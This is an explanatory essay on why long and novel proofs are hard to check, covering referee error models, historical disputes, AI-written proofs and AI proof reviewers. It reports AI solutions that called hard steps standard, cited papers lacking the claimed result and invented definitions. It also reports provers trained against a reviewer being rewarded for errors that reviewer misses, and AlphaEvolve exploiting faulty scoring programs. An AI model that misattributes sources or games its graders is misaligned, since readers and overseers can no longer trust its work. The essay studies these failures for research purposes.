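Asking the author for a proof does not guarantee a short one, even for a short claim. The explanation starts with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

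Suppose there were a computable function b such that every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most b(n) symbols. To find out whether a program halts on an input, we could write down the statement that it halts, count the symbols and calculate b(n). We could then check whether any string up to that length is a proof of the statement. There are finitely many such strings, and each check is mechanical.

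If the program halts, the statement has a proof, because a step-by-step record of the run can be turned into one. The search would then find a proof within the limit. If the program never halts, the statement is false, and a system that proves only true statements has no proof of it, so the search would find none. The search would therefore determine whether the program halts. No procedure can do this for every program, so the function b cannot exist.

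For any formula a computer can evaluate, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, some theorem of length n has a shortest proof longer than the formula gives. The argument does not identify these theorems, and a known proof may be much longer than the shortest one. Rubinstein's page on the Riemann proof lists a shortened version dated 25 November, five days after the original release.

### Stronger assumptions can shorten proofs

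The length of the shortest proof also depends on the axioms. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel described what is now called the *speed-up theorem*. For suitable formal systems, adding axioms that strengthen the system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. For example, if the function is 2ⁿ, some theorem provable in both systems has a proof of n symbols in the stronger one, but its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than 2ⁿ symbols.

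One example is a statement G in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. G states that G itself has no proof from these axioms shorter than a googolplex of symbols, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If G had a proof that short, checking the proof within Peano arithmetic would refute G, so the axioms would prove both G and its negation. If the axioms are consistent, G therefore has no proof that short, and G is true.

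Peano arithmetic can prove G by checking that no string shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that proof is itself at least a googolplex symbols long. There is no shorter proof, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If we add its consistency as an axiom, the reasoning in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of ordinary length.

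G was constructed for the purpose, but Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams) in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points. It states that for some number n, every such sequence of n trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with a thousand 2s in the tower. It has a short proof in a stronger system. Naming n would not make the statement easy to check, because n has to work for every such sequence.

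Mathematicians can also shorten a written proof by assuming intermediate results. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof, which he wrote with AI models, is only 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. A reader who grants all thirteen has much less to check, but has not checked the theorem itself. The full Lean proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 21 November Rubinstein reported that Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel had both accepted it.

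The table sorts four results by length and by whether they come with a certificate that a machine can check.

| | Certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **Short output** | The factors of RSA-896, two 135-digit numbers that one multiplication confirms | The claim that the record elliptic curve has rank exactly 32, since its 32 points prove only "at least" |
| **Long output** | The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which two kernels accepted | Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to that proof, which people have to read and which leaves thirteen statements unproved |

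## Why do length and novelty make a proof harder for people to check?

People have to read a document like Rubinstein's 265-page guide, and both the author and the readers can make mistakes on any page. In a simple model, each of a proof's n steps has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, that chance is about 2% for a proof of 20 steps and 63% for one of 1,000.

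If each of a proof's n steps is independently wrong with probability p, and a referee catches each error with probability d, an average of np(1 − d) errors remain after refereeing. With 1,000 steps, p = 0.001 and d = 0.9, the average is 0.1, so roughly one such proof in ten still contains an error. With 10,000 steps the average is 1, and almost two-thirds of such proofs still contain an error. To bring this back down to one in ten, the referee would have to miss 1% of errors instead of 10% while reading ten times as much. A second, equally good referee would achieve this if the two missed errors independently, because 10% of 10% is 1%. But two specialists in the same field are likely to trust the same familiar-looking steps, so the second probably adds less.

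### What the model gets wrong

Errors are rarely independent. They cluster because authors tend to make more of them in the hard parts of an argument than in the routine ones. If errors always came in groups of five, an average of one error per 1,000 steps would leave about 82% of 1,000-step proofs with no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Referees can also use this clustering to decide where to look. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, review studies of how mathematicians referee one another. Some found that referees "zoom out" to judge the main idea and the choice of tools, though eye-tracking experiments suggest that they read line by line.

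Many errors also do little damage. Tanswell and Berg use a definition in which a proof is *fixable* if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. For example, four days after OpenAI's October 2026 release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired, and they regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics. But this count covers only four days, and the errors that take longest to find may also be the hardest to fix.

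A theorem can also be true even if its proof fails. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it a year later (Fukui 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). The theorem had been true all along, but until the repair nobody knew whether the gap was minor or fatal. The model therefore overstates the risk that a theorem with a long proof is false. It is better at estimating the risk that the proof, as written, doesn't establish the theorem.

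### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process rather than through formal derivation. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the result in their own work. The three were arguing against plans to verify computer programs by formal proof, which they thought could never build the trust in programs that this process builds in theorems. In terms of the model, the referee is only the first of many checkers, and later ones may catch an error the referee misses.

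A reader may have to check many more steps than a proof writes out. Grigori Perelman, for example, posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Several teams then wrote long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in what he had left out, and mathematicians accepted the proof based on that work.

Checking works only if people read the proof. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found mistakes in two of his own papers years after publishing them. One relied on a false lemma at a key point, and the other, which was well known, made a false claim. He thought the errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. If he was right, the parts of a proof most likely to contain errors can also be the ones people check least. The problem can affect entire fields. From the 1880s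 to the 1930s, the Italian school of algebraic geometry published deep theorems on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound, and some of the claims were false.

### Two proofs that nobody could referee in full

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and relied on three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of referees, who reported several years later that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

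The referees were only 99% certain because they could not finish checking the proof, not because they had found a suspicious step. In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales decided to have a computer check everything, both text and computation. His project, Flyspeck, completed a formal proof in August 2014, after about eleven years of work with the tools of that time.

The classification of the finite simple groups shows a different kind of failure. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but one case, that of the "quasithin" groups, was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages.

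The error model doesn't account for such a gap, because every written step could have been correct. An entire piece was missing from a proof spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. A referee could have checked any one article perfectly without noticing, and nobody refereed the whole proof. According to Tanswell and Berg, the mathematicians involved still expect the proof to contain many errors but believe they can all be fixed. The two philosophers compare this to an author who stands by every sentence of a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong. Mathematicians are still writing a second, more unified version of the proof.

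### How carefully do referees read?

Fukui collects evidence that most papers get far less attention than Hales's did. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and he thought most of them, are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen that they first ask for quick opinions on whether a result is important. Checking correctness comes later, takes a long time and never guarantees that the result is right. Another study found that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than work in other fields, although mathematicians publish very few corrections.

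These findings suggest that d is often well below 0.9, but they don't give a value for it. We also can't estimate it from how often two referees agree. The philosopher of mathematics Benedikt Löwe has shown that such measures can't be used to tell whether referees judge correctness reliably. For example, two referees who both skip the difficult lemma will agree that the paper is fine.

Length can also discourage people from checking a proof at all. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper in 2026 that claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for a mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle error that is hard to find in a long paper, and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested formalising the argument in Lean instead. When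 Fukui did so, with AI agents writing most of the code, he found that his last step rested on a claim he had never proved. The reviewer had not read the paper closely and was right to doubt it, but a correct proof of the same length by the same author would probably have received the same reply.

### New ideas have to be learned first

Novelty also makes a proof harder to check, because readers have to learn what a new definition means, usually by working through examples, before they can judge any step that uses it. When a proof cites a known theorem, readers only have to confirm that the author has stated it correctly and that its conditions hold, however long the theorem's own proof is.

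Learning the new definitions in a proof can take longer than reading the proof itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem from the topologist Sucharit Sarkar about a kind of geometric object that he and his co-authors had just defined. He wrote that the hard part was understanding the definition, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to deduce after that. He and his co-authors proved one of them in about an hour.

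Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture shows how hard it can be to check a long, novel proof. The conjecture says, roughly, that when two whole numbers a and b with no common factor add up to c, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 5 = 9, that product is 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, which is well above 9. For 1 + 8 = 9, it is only 2 × 3 = 6. In 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

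Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 and said no small modification could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading of his work. In 2021 his institute's journal published the papers. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, but a special committee handled the papers without him. The proof has passed refereeing, but most mathematicians don't accept it.

The model assumes that once someone points to an error, everyone can see it. In the abc dispute, both sides have known since 2018 exactly which step is in question, and they still disagree about whether it follows. More referees might not help, because a new referee would first have to learn the theory, and the dispute is partly about how to understand it. Most errors in proofs built from standard concepts don't lead to such a stalemate. For example, Katz's questions persuaded Wiles that his proof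 had an error.

Even ordinary specialised work has few qualified readers. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and AI agents to settle open problems about Banach spaces, a central object of study in analysis. They chose the field because they knew it well enough to check the results. Checking meant reading each proof, testing whether the cited theorems applied, comparing the result with the original question and rewriting the argument clearly.

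### An AI disproof built from known tools

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. A square grid repeats some distances many times. On a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Larger grids allow distances that occur in more ways, so the number of equal distances grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, in the sense that for any fixed ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing larger and larger sets of points that exceed the limit for one fixed ε.

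Although the model had constructed something, people had to read the proof to check it, because nobody could count the distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that their version of the argument works for an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits for n^(1+ε) to reach even twice n.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the model's argument because he knew the relevant area, and he writes that it did not take him long to convince himself. Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems of ever higher degree, while using a fixed set of primes. Theorems from the 1960s supply an infinite sequence of suitable systems, so specialists could accept that part on the basis of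 a citation. Will Sawin simplified the argument by noticing that one prime was enough where the model had used many. The mathematicians' final version takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the mathematicians, thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer argument.

### Gowers's hint sequences

W. T. Gowers, who also contributed to the remarks, suggests measuring how much a proof adds to what experts know by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The proof's difficulty is then roughly k, the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that is enough. An expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series of that length, so Gowers refines the measure to about 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hints. Each extra bit of hint doubles the first term.

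For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is one bit of information, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers would count it as more because almost everyone believed the conjecture. A second hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, though he doubted that this would be enough to finish the proof. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would still be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result about distinct distances would need a much longer list, because it introduced several surprising ideas to the subject.

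Gowers meant this as a measure of how hard a proof is to find. A reader who has the proof already has the hints, and it no longer matters that nobody expected a counterexample. The effort of checking is closer to t, so a very surprising argument can be easy to check. A long hint sequence makes checking hard mainly when the hints introduce concepts that the reader has to learn. The measure also depends on the expert. Gowers, for example, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

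### The reverse centaur argument

Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof by a language model is harder to check than a human one. They use Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur*. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, such as a chess player who trains with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine leads and a person watches for its mistakes, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. People are bad at this because they lose concentration when almost everything they see is correct.

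Mathematicians also rely on shortcuts learned from human proofs. They assume that the author writes in good faith and that no competent author would get the routine parts wrong, so they concentrate on the main ideas. According to Tanswell and Berg, a language model's errors can be anywhere, including the routine parts, so readers have to be equally vigilant throughout. The model's fluent style makes this harder. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and that AI "has broken that signal". In his own essay, he adds that good human proofs have what he calls natural friction, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows where the author struggled but which an AI system can polish away.

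Tanswell and Berg conclude that checking will become harder as AI models improve, because rarer errors take more vigilance to catch. In the model, d falls as p falls.

### What the First Proof referees found

The second batch of First Proof, the project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives the best detailed evidence on what it is like to referee AI proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues chose ten problems whose human proofs took at most eight pages. Several AI models tried the problems beforehand and solved none. At the end of May 2026, four systems had up to 24 hours to write solutions of at most 12 pages, with no human help. Three were *harnesses*, programs that call an AI model many times and have it check its own work. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which answered a single prompt.

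About 30 specialists graded the 39 solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting. (One system had one fewer solution because of a technical fault.) Two or three referees graded each solution, seeing a random animal name instead of the system's name. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to correct the error without anyone reviewing the correction. Editors made the final decisions.

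| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

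Like Tao, the referees repeatedly found that AI solutions passed quickly over the hardest step, often by calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain it. One solution to a geometry problem deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem almost identical to the statement it was supposed to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the theorem isn't in that paper. Another solution invented a definition of the central concept and supported it with a paper that predates the concept. A third made a subtler mistake at the step on which the proof depended, citing a result that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere. The report notes that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this mistake.

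Even correct solutions could be hard to check. One referee called a proof essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because it tangled technical arguments together without explanation. Another solution justified the trivial fact that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A third used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to guess what it meant. None of the solutions to the two problems about shapes included a figure, although mathematicians in those fields rely on figures.

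The exercise also gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. If all 30 referees worked for two days, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution of at most 12 pages. At that rate, Alpöge's Riemann proof, which would fill 60,000 pages as prose, would take more than 20 years of expert time to check, without a day off. It could take much longer, since First Proof's referees knew that a short proof existed and could compare the solutions with it. Tanswell and Berg point out that tests of this kind make checking easier than it would be for a new result.

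First Proof does not directly test whether AI proofs are harder to check than human ones. A direct test would require referees to grade human and AI proofs of the same statements without knowing which were which. First Proof also cannot count errors that every referee missed.

By October the systems made fewer errors, but their writing had improved less. First Proof (2026) reported that in the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. For the first time, a wrong answer lost points, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Even ProofCouncil had negative average exposition scores on a third of its solutions. Because both the problems and the scoring had changed, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the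 two batches into one success rate.

### AI models prove theorems in their own style

AI proofs may be hard for people to check partly because of which definitions, axioms and earlier results they build on. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only what Euclid had established before each one. They then compared the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions cited in each proof with those cited in a standard English translation.

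The similarity score for two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number that appear in either. Separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.68 against each other but only 0.37 against Euclid. About 40% of the model's citations were to foundations such as definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human text. For one proposition about proportions, Euclid cites three earlier theorems and argues by contradiction, whereas the model built its argument from the definition of proportion. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for the translation of Euclid. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

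Part of the gap comes from different citation practices, since Euclid often uses a definition without citing it, while the models had to list everything they used. But this doesn't explain why the models also cited theorems from further back than Euclid did.

In the error model, an author who builds a proof from the ground up adds steps but makes each one more elementary. This could make the proof easier to check line by line but harder to follow as a whole. The researchers expect such proofs to be less readable, but they did not test this with readers. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds in modern research, where citing a single theorem may replace hundreds of pages of argument.

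### Replies to the reverse centaur argument

Even if better models make checking harder, which is plausible, more errors won't necessarily get through. Suppose the chance of an error in each step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and readers become so complacent that the share of errors they catch falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In a proof of 1,000 steps, the average number of surviving errors still drops from 0.1 to 0.05. Even if readers caught nothing, it would only return to 0.1. Complacency is a greater danger if people respond to better models by accepting much longer proofs, since ten times as many steps cancels a tenfold reduction in the error rate per step.

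Tanswell and Berg could accept this arithmetic, because their main concern is justification rather than reliability. They compare AI proofs to probabilistic tests for primes, which can be less likely to err than an ordinary proof but don't count as one. In their view, people can trust one another's proofs because they share a biology and a culture and so rarely understand a concept differently. A language model might have used a concept correctly in every case so far and still use it differently in the next. The invented definition in First Proof shows that this worry is plausible, although that referee noticed it.

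The First Proof reports also give reason to doubt that AI errors can be anywhere. If the worst ones tend to be in steps called "standard" or in citations for exactly the result needed, referees can learn to check those places first, just as they learned where human authors tend to make mistakes. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that readers who know the AI style can anticipate it. These habits may stop working as newer models make different mistakes. Referees also report the errors that are easiest to find, so harder ones may be elsewhere. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the unit distance remarks, thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians aren't prepared enough for this.

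The unit distance disproof shows that experts can check an AI proof quickly when it is short and uses tools they know. But this case was favourable because people at OpenAI had already used an AI tool to improve the exposition, and nine mathematicians focused on one result, whereas the October release addressed 372 problems.

Others reply that a computer should do the checking. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, argues that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if it writes a formal proof of a theorem that people have already stated, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof. Tanswell and Berg answer that a language model also has to translate informal proofs into formal ones, and that this is where the process can fail. The proof assistant may reject a bad translation of a correct proof, or accept a translation that fixes an error in the original,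 as when a chatbot silently corrected the faulty factorisation. This is a good objection if the aim is to know whether the written proof is valid, but a much weaker one in Ringer's case, where people have fixed the statement and only want to know whether it is true.

A machine could also take over the search for errors without a formal proof, by reading the informal one and flagging suspicious steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests such AI reviewers on 16 of the second-batch solutions on which First Proof's referees agreed, 13 of them flawed and three correct.

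## How well do AI reviewers find errors in long proofs?

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proof once and lists the errors it finds. A model can be good at solving problems and still review proofs badly. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but it graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*.

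A model's answers vary from run to run, so users can have it read the same proof several times and combine the results. If they reject the proof whenever any run reports an error, they miss fewer real errors than with a single run but get more false alarms. Taking a vote among the runs rejects fewer proofs than this rule does.

Another method, pseudo-formalization, uses a language model to rewrite the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checks one block at a time, taking as given the conclusions of any other blocks that block depends on. A proof twice as long needs about twice as many blocks, but the blocks needn't be longer. This helps because language models tend to do worse as the text gets longer. In one solution to an Olympiad problem, an early result showed that a certain set could not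 contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The model found the error once the rewriting had put the early result next to the lemma.

The rewriting can go wrong by repairing an error in the original or adding a new one. To reduce this risk, a model compares the two versions and corrects any differences. Even a proof whose blocks are all correct may prove the wrong theorem, so for research problems the developers added a check that the final statement matches the question.

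*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, which uses one model to find possible errors in a proof and a second to check them. The first model searches the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts of it. The second model, which may be another copy of the first, receives the full proof along with one alleged error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof only if the second model confirms a serious error.

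Confirming reported errors becomes more important as proofs get longer. Suppose a model raises a false alarm on 1% of sound blocks, independently of one another. A correct proof of 20 blocks then has an 82% chance of passing without a false alarm, but one of 200 blocks has only a 13% chance. If a second model dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, the chance for 200 blocks rises to 82%, but the second model will also dismiss some real errors.

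### Why false alarms waste expert time

*False acceptance* means passing a flawed proof, and *false rejection* means rejecting a correct one. Suppose an expert receives 100 AI-written proofs, of which 10 are correct, and needs a day to read each. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms rejects 81 of the 90 flawed proofs but also 8 of the 10 correct ones. The expert reads the 11 that pass and finds 2 correct proofs. To recover the other 8, the expert has to read the 89 rejected proofs too, so the reviewer saves no time. A reviewer that raises fewer false alarms might reject only 54 of the flawed proofs and 1 of the correct ones. The expert then reads 45 proofs and finds 9 correct ones, which saves 55 days but misses one correct proof.

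Nie and colleagues give a general formula. If a share p of the proofs is correct, a is the rate of false acceptance and r the rate of false rejection, the expert reads an average of

1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r))

proofs for each correct one found. For the cautious reviewer, this is 1 + (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 5. When correct proofs are rare, p is small and even a modest rate of false acceptance means a lot of reading. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections and try to catch as many flawed proofs as possible within it.

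### Tests on mistakes in research papers

To test AI reviewers on real mistakes, the pseudo-formalization researchers collected 100 papers that mathematicians had posted to arXiv between 2023 and 2025 and later corrected. They used the mathematicians' revision notes to locate 109 errors. Many did not affect the main result, but in one paper the failure of Lemma 5 left the author unsure whether the main theorem was true.

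GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after reviewing each paper eight times, although it did somewhat better when it read the papers in blocks rather than whole. It also reported several other errors per paper. Some of these may be real but undisclosed mistakes, so there could be fewer false alarms than it seems. However, a reviewer got credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection was wrong.

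The researchers scored the 16 solutions from First Proof more strictly, because First Proof's referees had explained what was wrong. They gave GPT-5.5, a stronger model, access to the web and told it to look up cited definitions and results, but blocked pages where it could have found the referees' reports. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the 24 errors, and 77% of the errors it reported were real. When the model read each solution whole, it found 54%, with almost the same share of false alarms. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, so the test provides very little evidence about how often these methods reject correct proofs.

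The block method still helped with stronger models. On 35 of the arXiv papers, it beat whole-paper reading with all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

### Catching flawed proofs without losing correct ones

Nie and colleagues used weaker models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate a reviewer facing problems too hard for it to solve. They tested the models on three collections of proofs. Putnam100 comes from a university mathematics competition, Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level solutions from First Proof. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. The last column shows the results after the researchers also trained the model that confirms errors.

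| Collection | Vote among 16 readings | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Taking more votes gave only limited gains, because it measures a model's judgment of a proof more precisely but doesn't improve that judgment. Judging a single alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 at telling flawed proofs from correct ones and 0.90 at telling serious errors from spurious or minor ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

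The confirming model also improved other reviewers. When Nie and colleagues added it to the block method on Hard2Verify, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from 90% to 94% under the 5% limit. With no false rejections allowed, it rose from zero to 93%.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers chose the threshold for rejection using the same proofs on which they report results, whereas a user would have to set it in advance. The 90% for Putnam100 is especially hard to interpret because all the correct proofs there are official solutions and all the flawed ones came from AI models. Training may have taught the model to recognise who wrote a proof as well as to judge whether an error is serious. On FirstProof-Eval, which was not used in training, the improvement was much smaller.

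### Is length the problem?

GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify's competition solutions but only about 60% of those in the arXiv papers. The papers are longer, which fits the idea that reviewers miss a larger share of errors in longer proofs, but they also contain harder mathematics. GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the errors even in First Proof solutions of at most 12 pages.

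Nie and colleagues' results don't show a steady decline either. The solutions in FirstProof-Eval are substantially longer than those in Putnam100, but with a 5% limit on false rejections, voting with gpt-oss-120b caught almost the same share of flawed proofs in both. With a 10% limit, it caught 49% in the longer set and 46% in the shorter one. Voting with gpt-5-mini under the 5% limit caught only 43% in the longer set, compared with 58% in the shorter one. Searching smaller parts of a proof helped at first, but most of the benefit came from splitting it twice.

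AI models can fail even on short proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models released since late 2024 15 kinds of task that involved writing, checking or completing proofs in very simple logical languages. A program checks every step. The problems and answers take up a few pages at most, so running out of space can't explain the failures. On one of the proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 35%, and no model could solve the hardest tasks.

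Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when it appeared alone. The models could evidently spot these errors but failed to do so in the middle of an argument. This may be why splitting a proof into blocks helps even when the proof isn't especially long.

None of these comparisons separates a proof's length from its difficulty. Researchers could separate them by planting the same error in several versions of a proof, some with many more correct steps than others. The extra steps would have to be real ones rather than padding, which AI-written proofs already contain. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten proofs as far as possible without changing the argument. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. Some long proofs may therefore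 be easier to review if a model condenses them first, but a reviewer would have to check that this didn't remove an error.

### Author and reviewer with the same blind spots

An AI company can easily have one copy of a model write a proof and another copy review it. If the first copy relies on a false lemma because it resembles a true one, the second may accept the lemma for the same reason. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models judged proofs almost as well as humans but could be less reliable when judging their own solutions. AI judges also tend to favour their own answers and longer ones.

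Repeated readings by one model can miss many of the same errors. On the First Proof solutions, a single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, and further runs raised the total only to 71%, or about one more error out of 24. If runs missed errors independently, a second run would have found 66% of the remaining 34% and raised the total to 88%. Repeating the whole-proof reading added almost nothing. Part of the overlap in the block method could come from the rewriting, since all its runs used the same blocks and would have lacked the same information.

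AI reviewers from different companies can miss the same error. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify also ran on commercial models for this work, so current AI could find the error. A more systematic search may have made the difference, but this is one case, chosen by OSVerify's developers.

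Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In every paper, it found at least one substantial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed these mistakes. All the main conclusions held after corrections. Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in these papers, so we don't know what share OSVerify missed.

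Training can make the overlap worse. For its system DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reviewer to find problems in proofs, then used the reviewer's scores as rewards to train the model that writes them. This encourages the model to avoid errors that the reviewer can detect, but it also rewards proofs with errors that the reviewer overlooks. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited faulty scoring programs. A company that trains a model this way needs to test it with reviewers not used in its training.

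### Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft

AI review can also help human authors. Alessandro Masullo had worked on his draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 12 years when Ravi Vakil posted it on 20 November 2026. Vakil had planned to have experts read it for another year first, but Alpöge's announcement led him to release it early. Torres notes that the readers who reported problems within about eight hours had used different AI models. Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

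Many of the gaps were easy to see once a reader reached the right page. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes several. Masullo's method is to prove a formula for finitely many primes and then extend it to all primes. The section that should combine the parts of the argument, on page 514, contains only a heading and the footnote "Include section." The chapter that should derive the Riemann hypothesis is two pages long, and one of its theorems stops after introducing a number field. Seventeen cross-references appear as question marks.

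A search for question marks would have found some of these gaps without any AI. One reader, using AI tools on the draft, reached the more useful conclusion that the first six chapters were mostly complete and seemed to contain a real contribution, but that the draft lacked the step to all primes, which is almost as hard as the hypothesis itself. To see this, the reader had to understand what the missing section was for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready.

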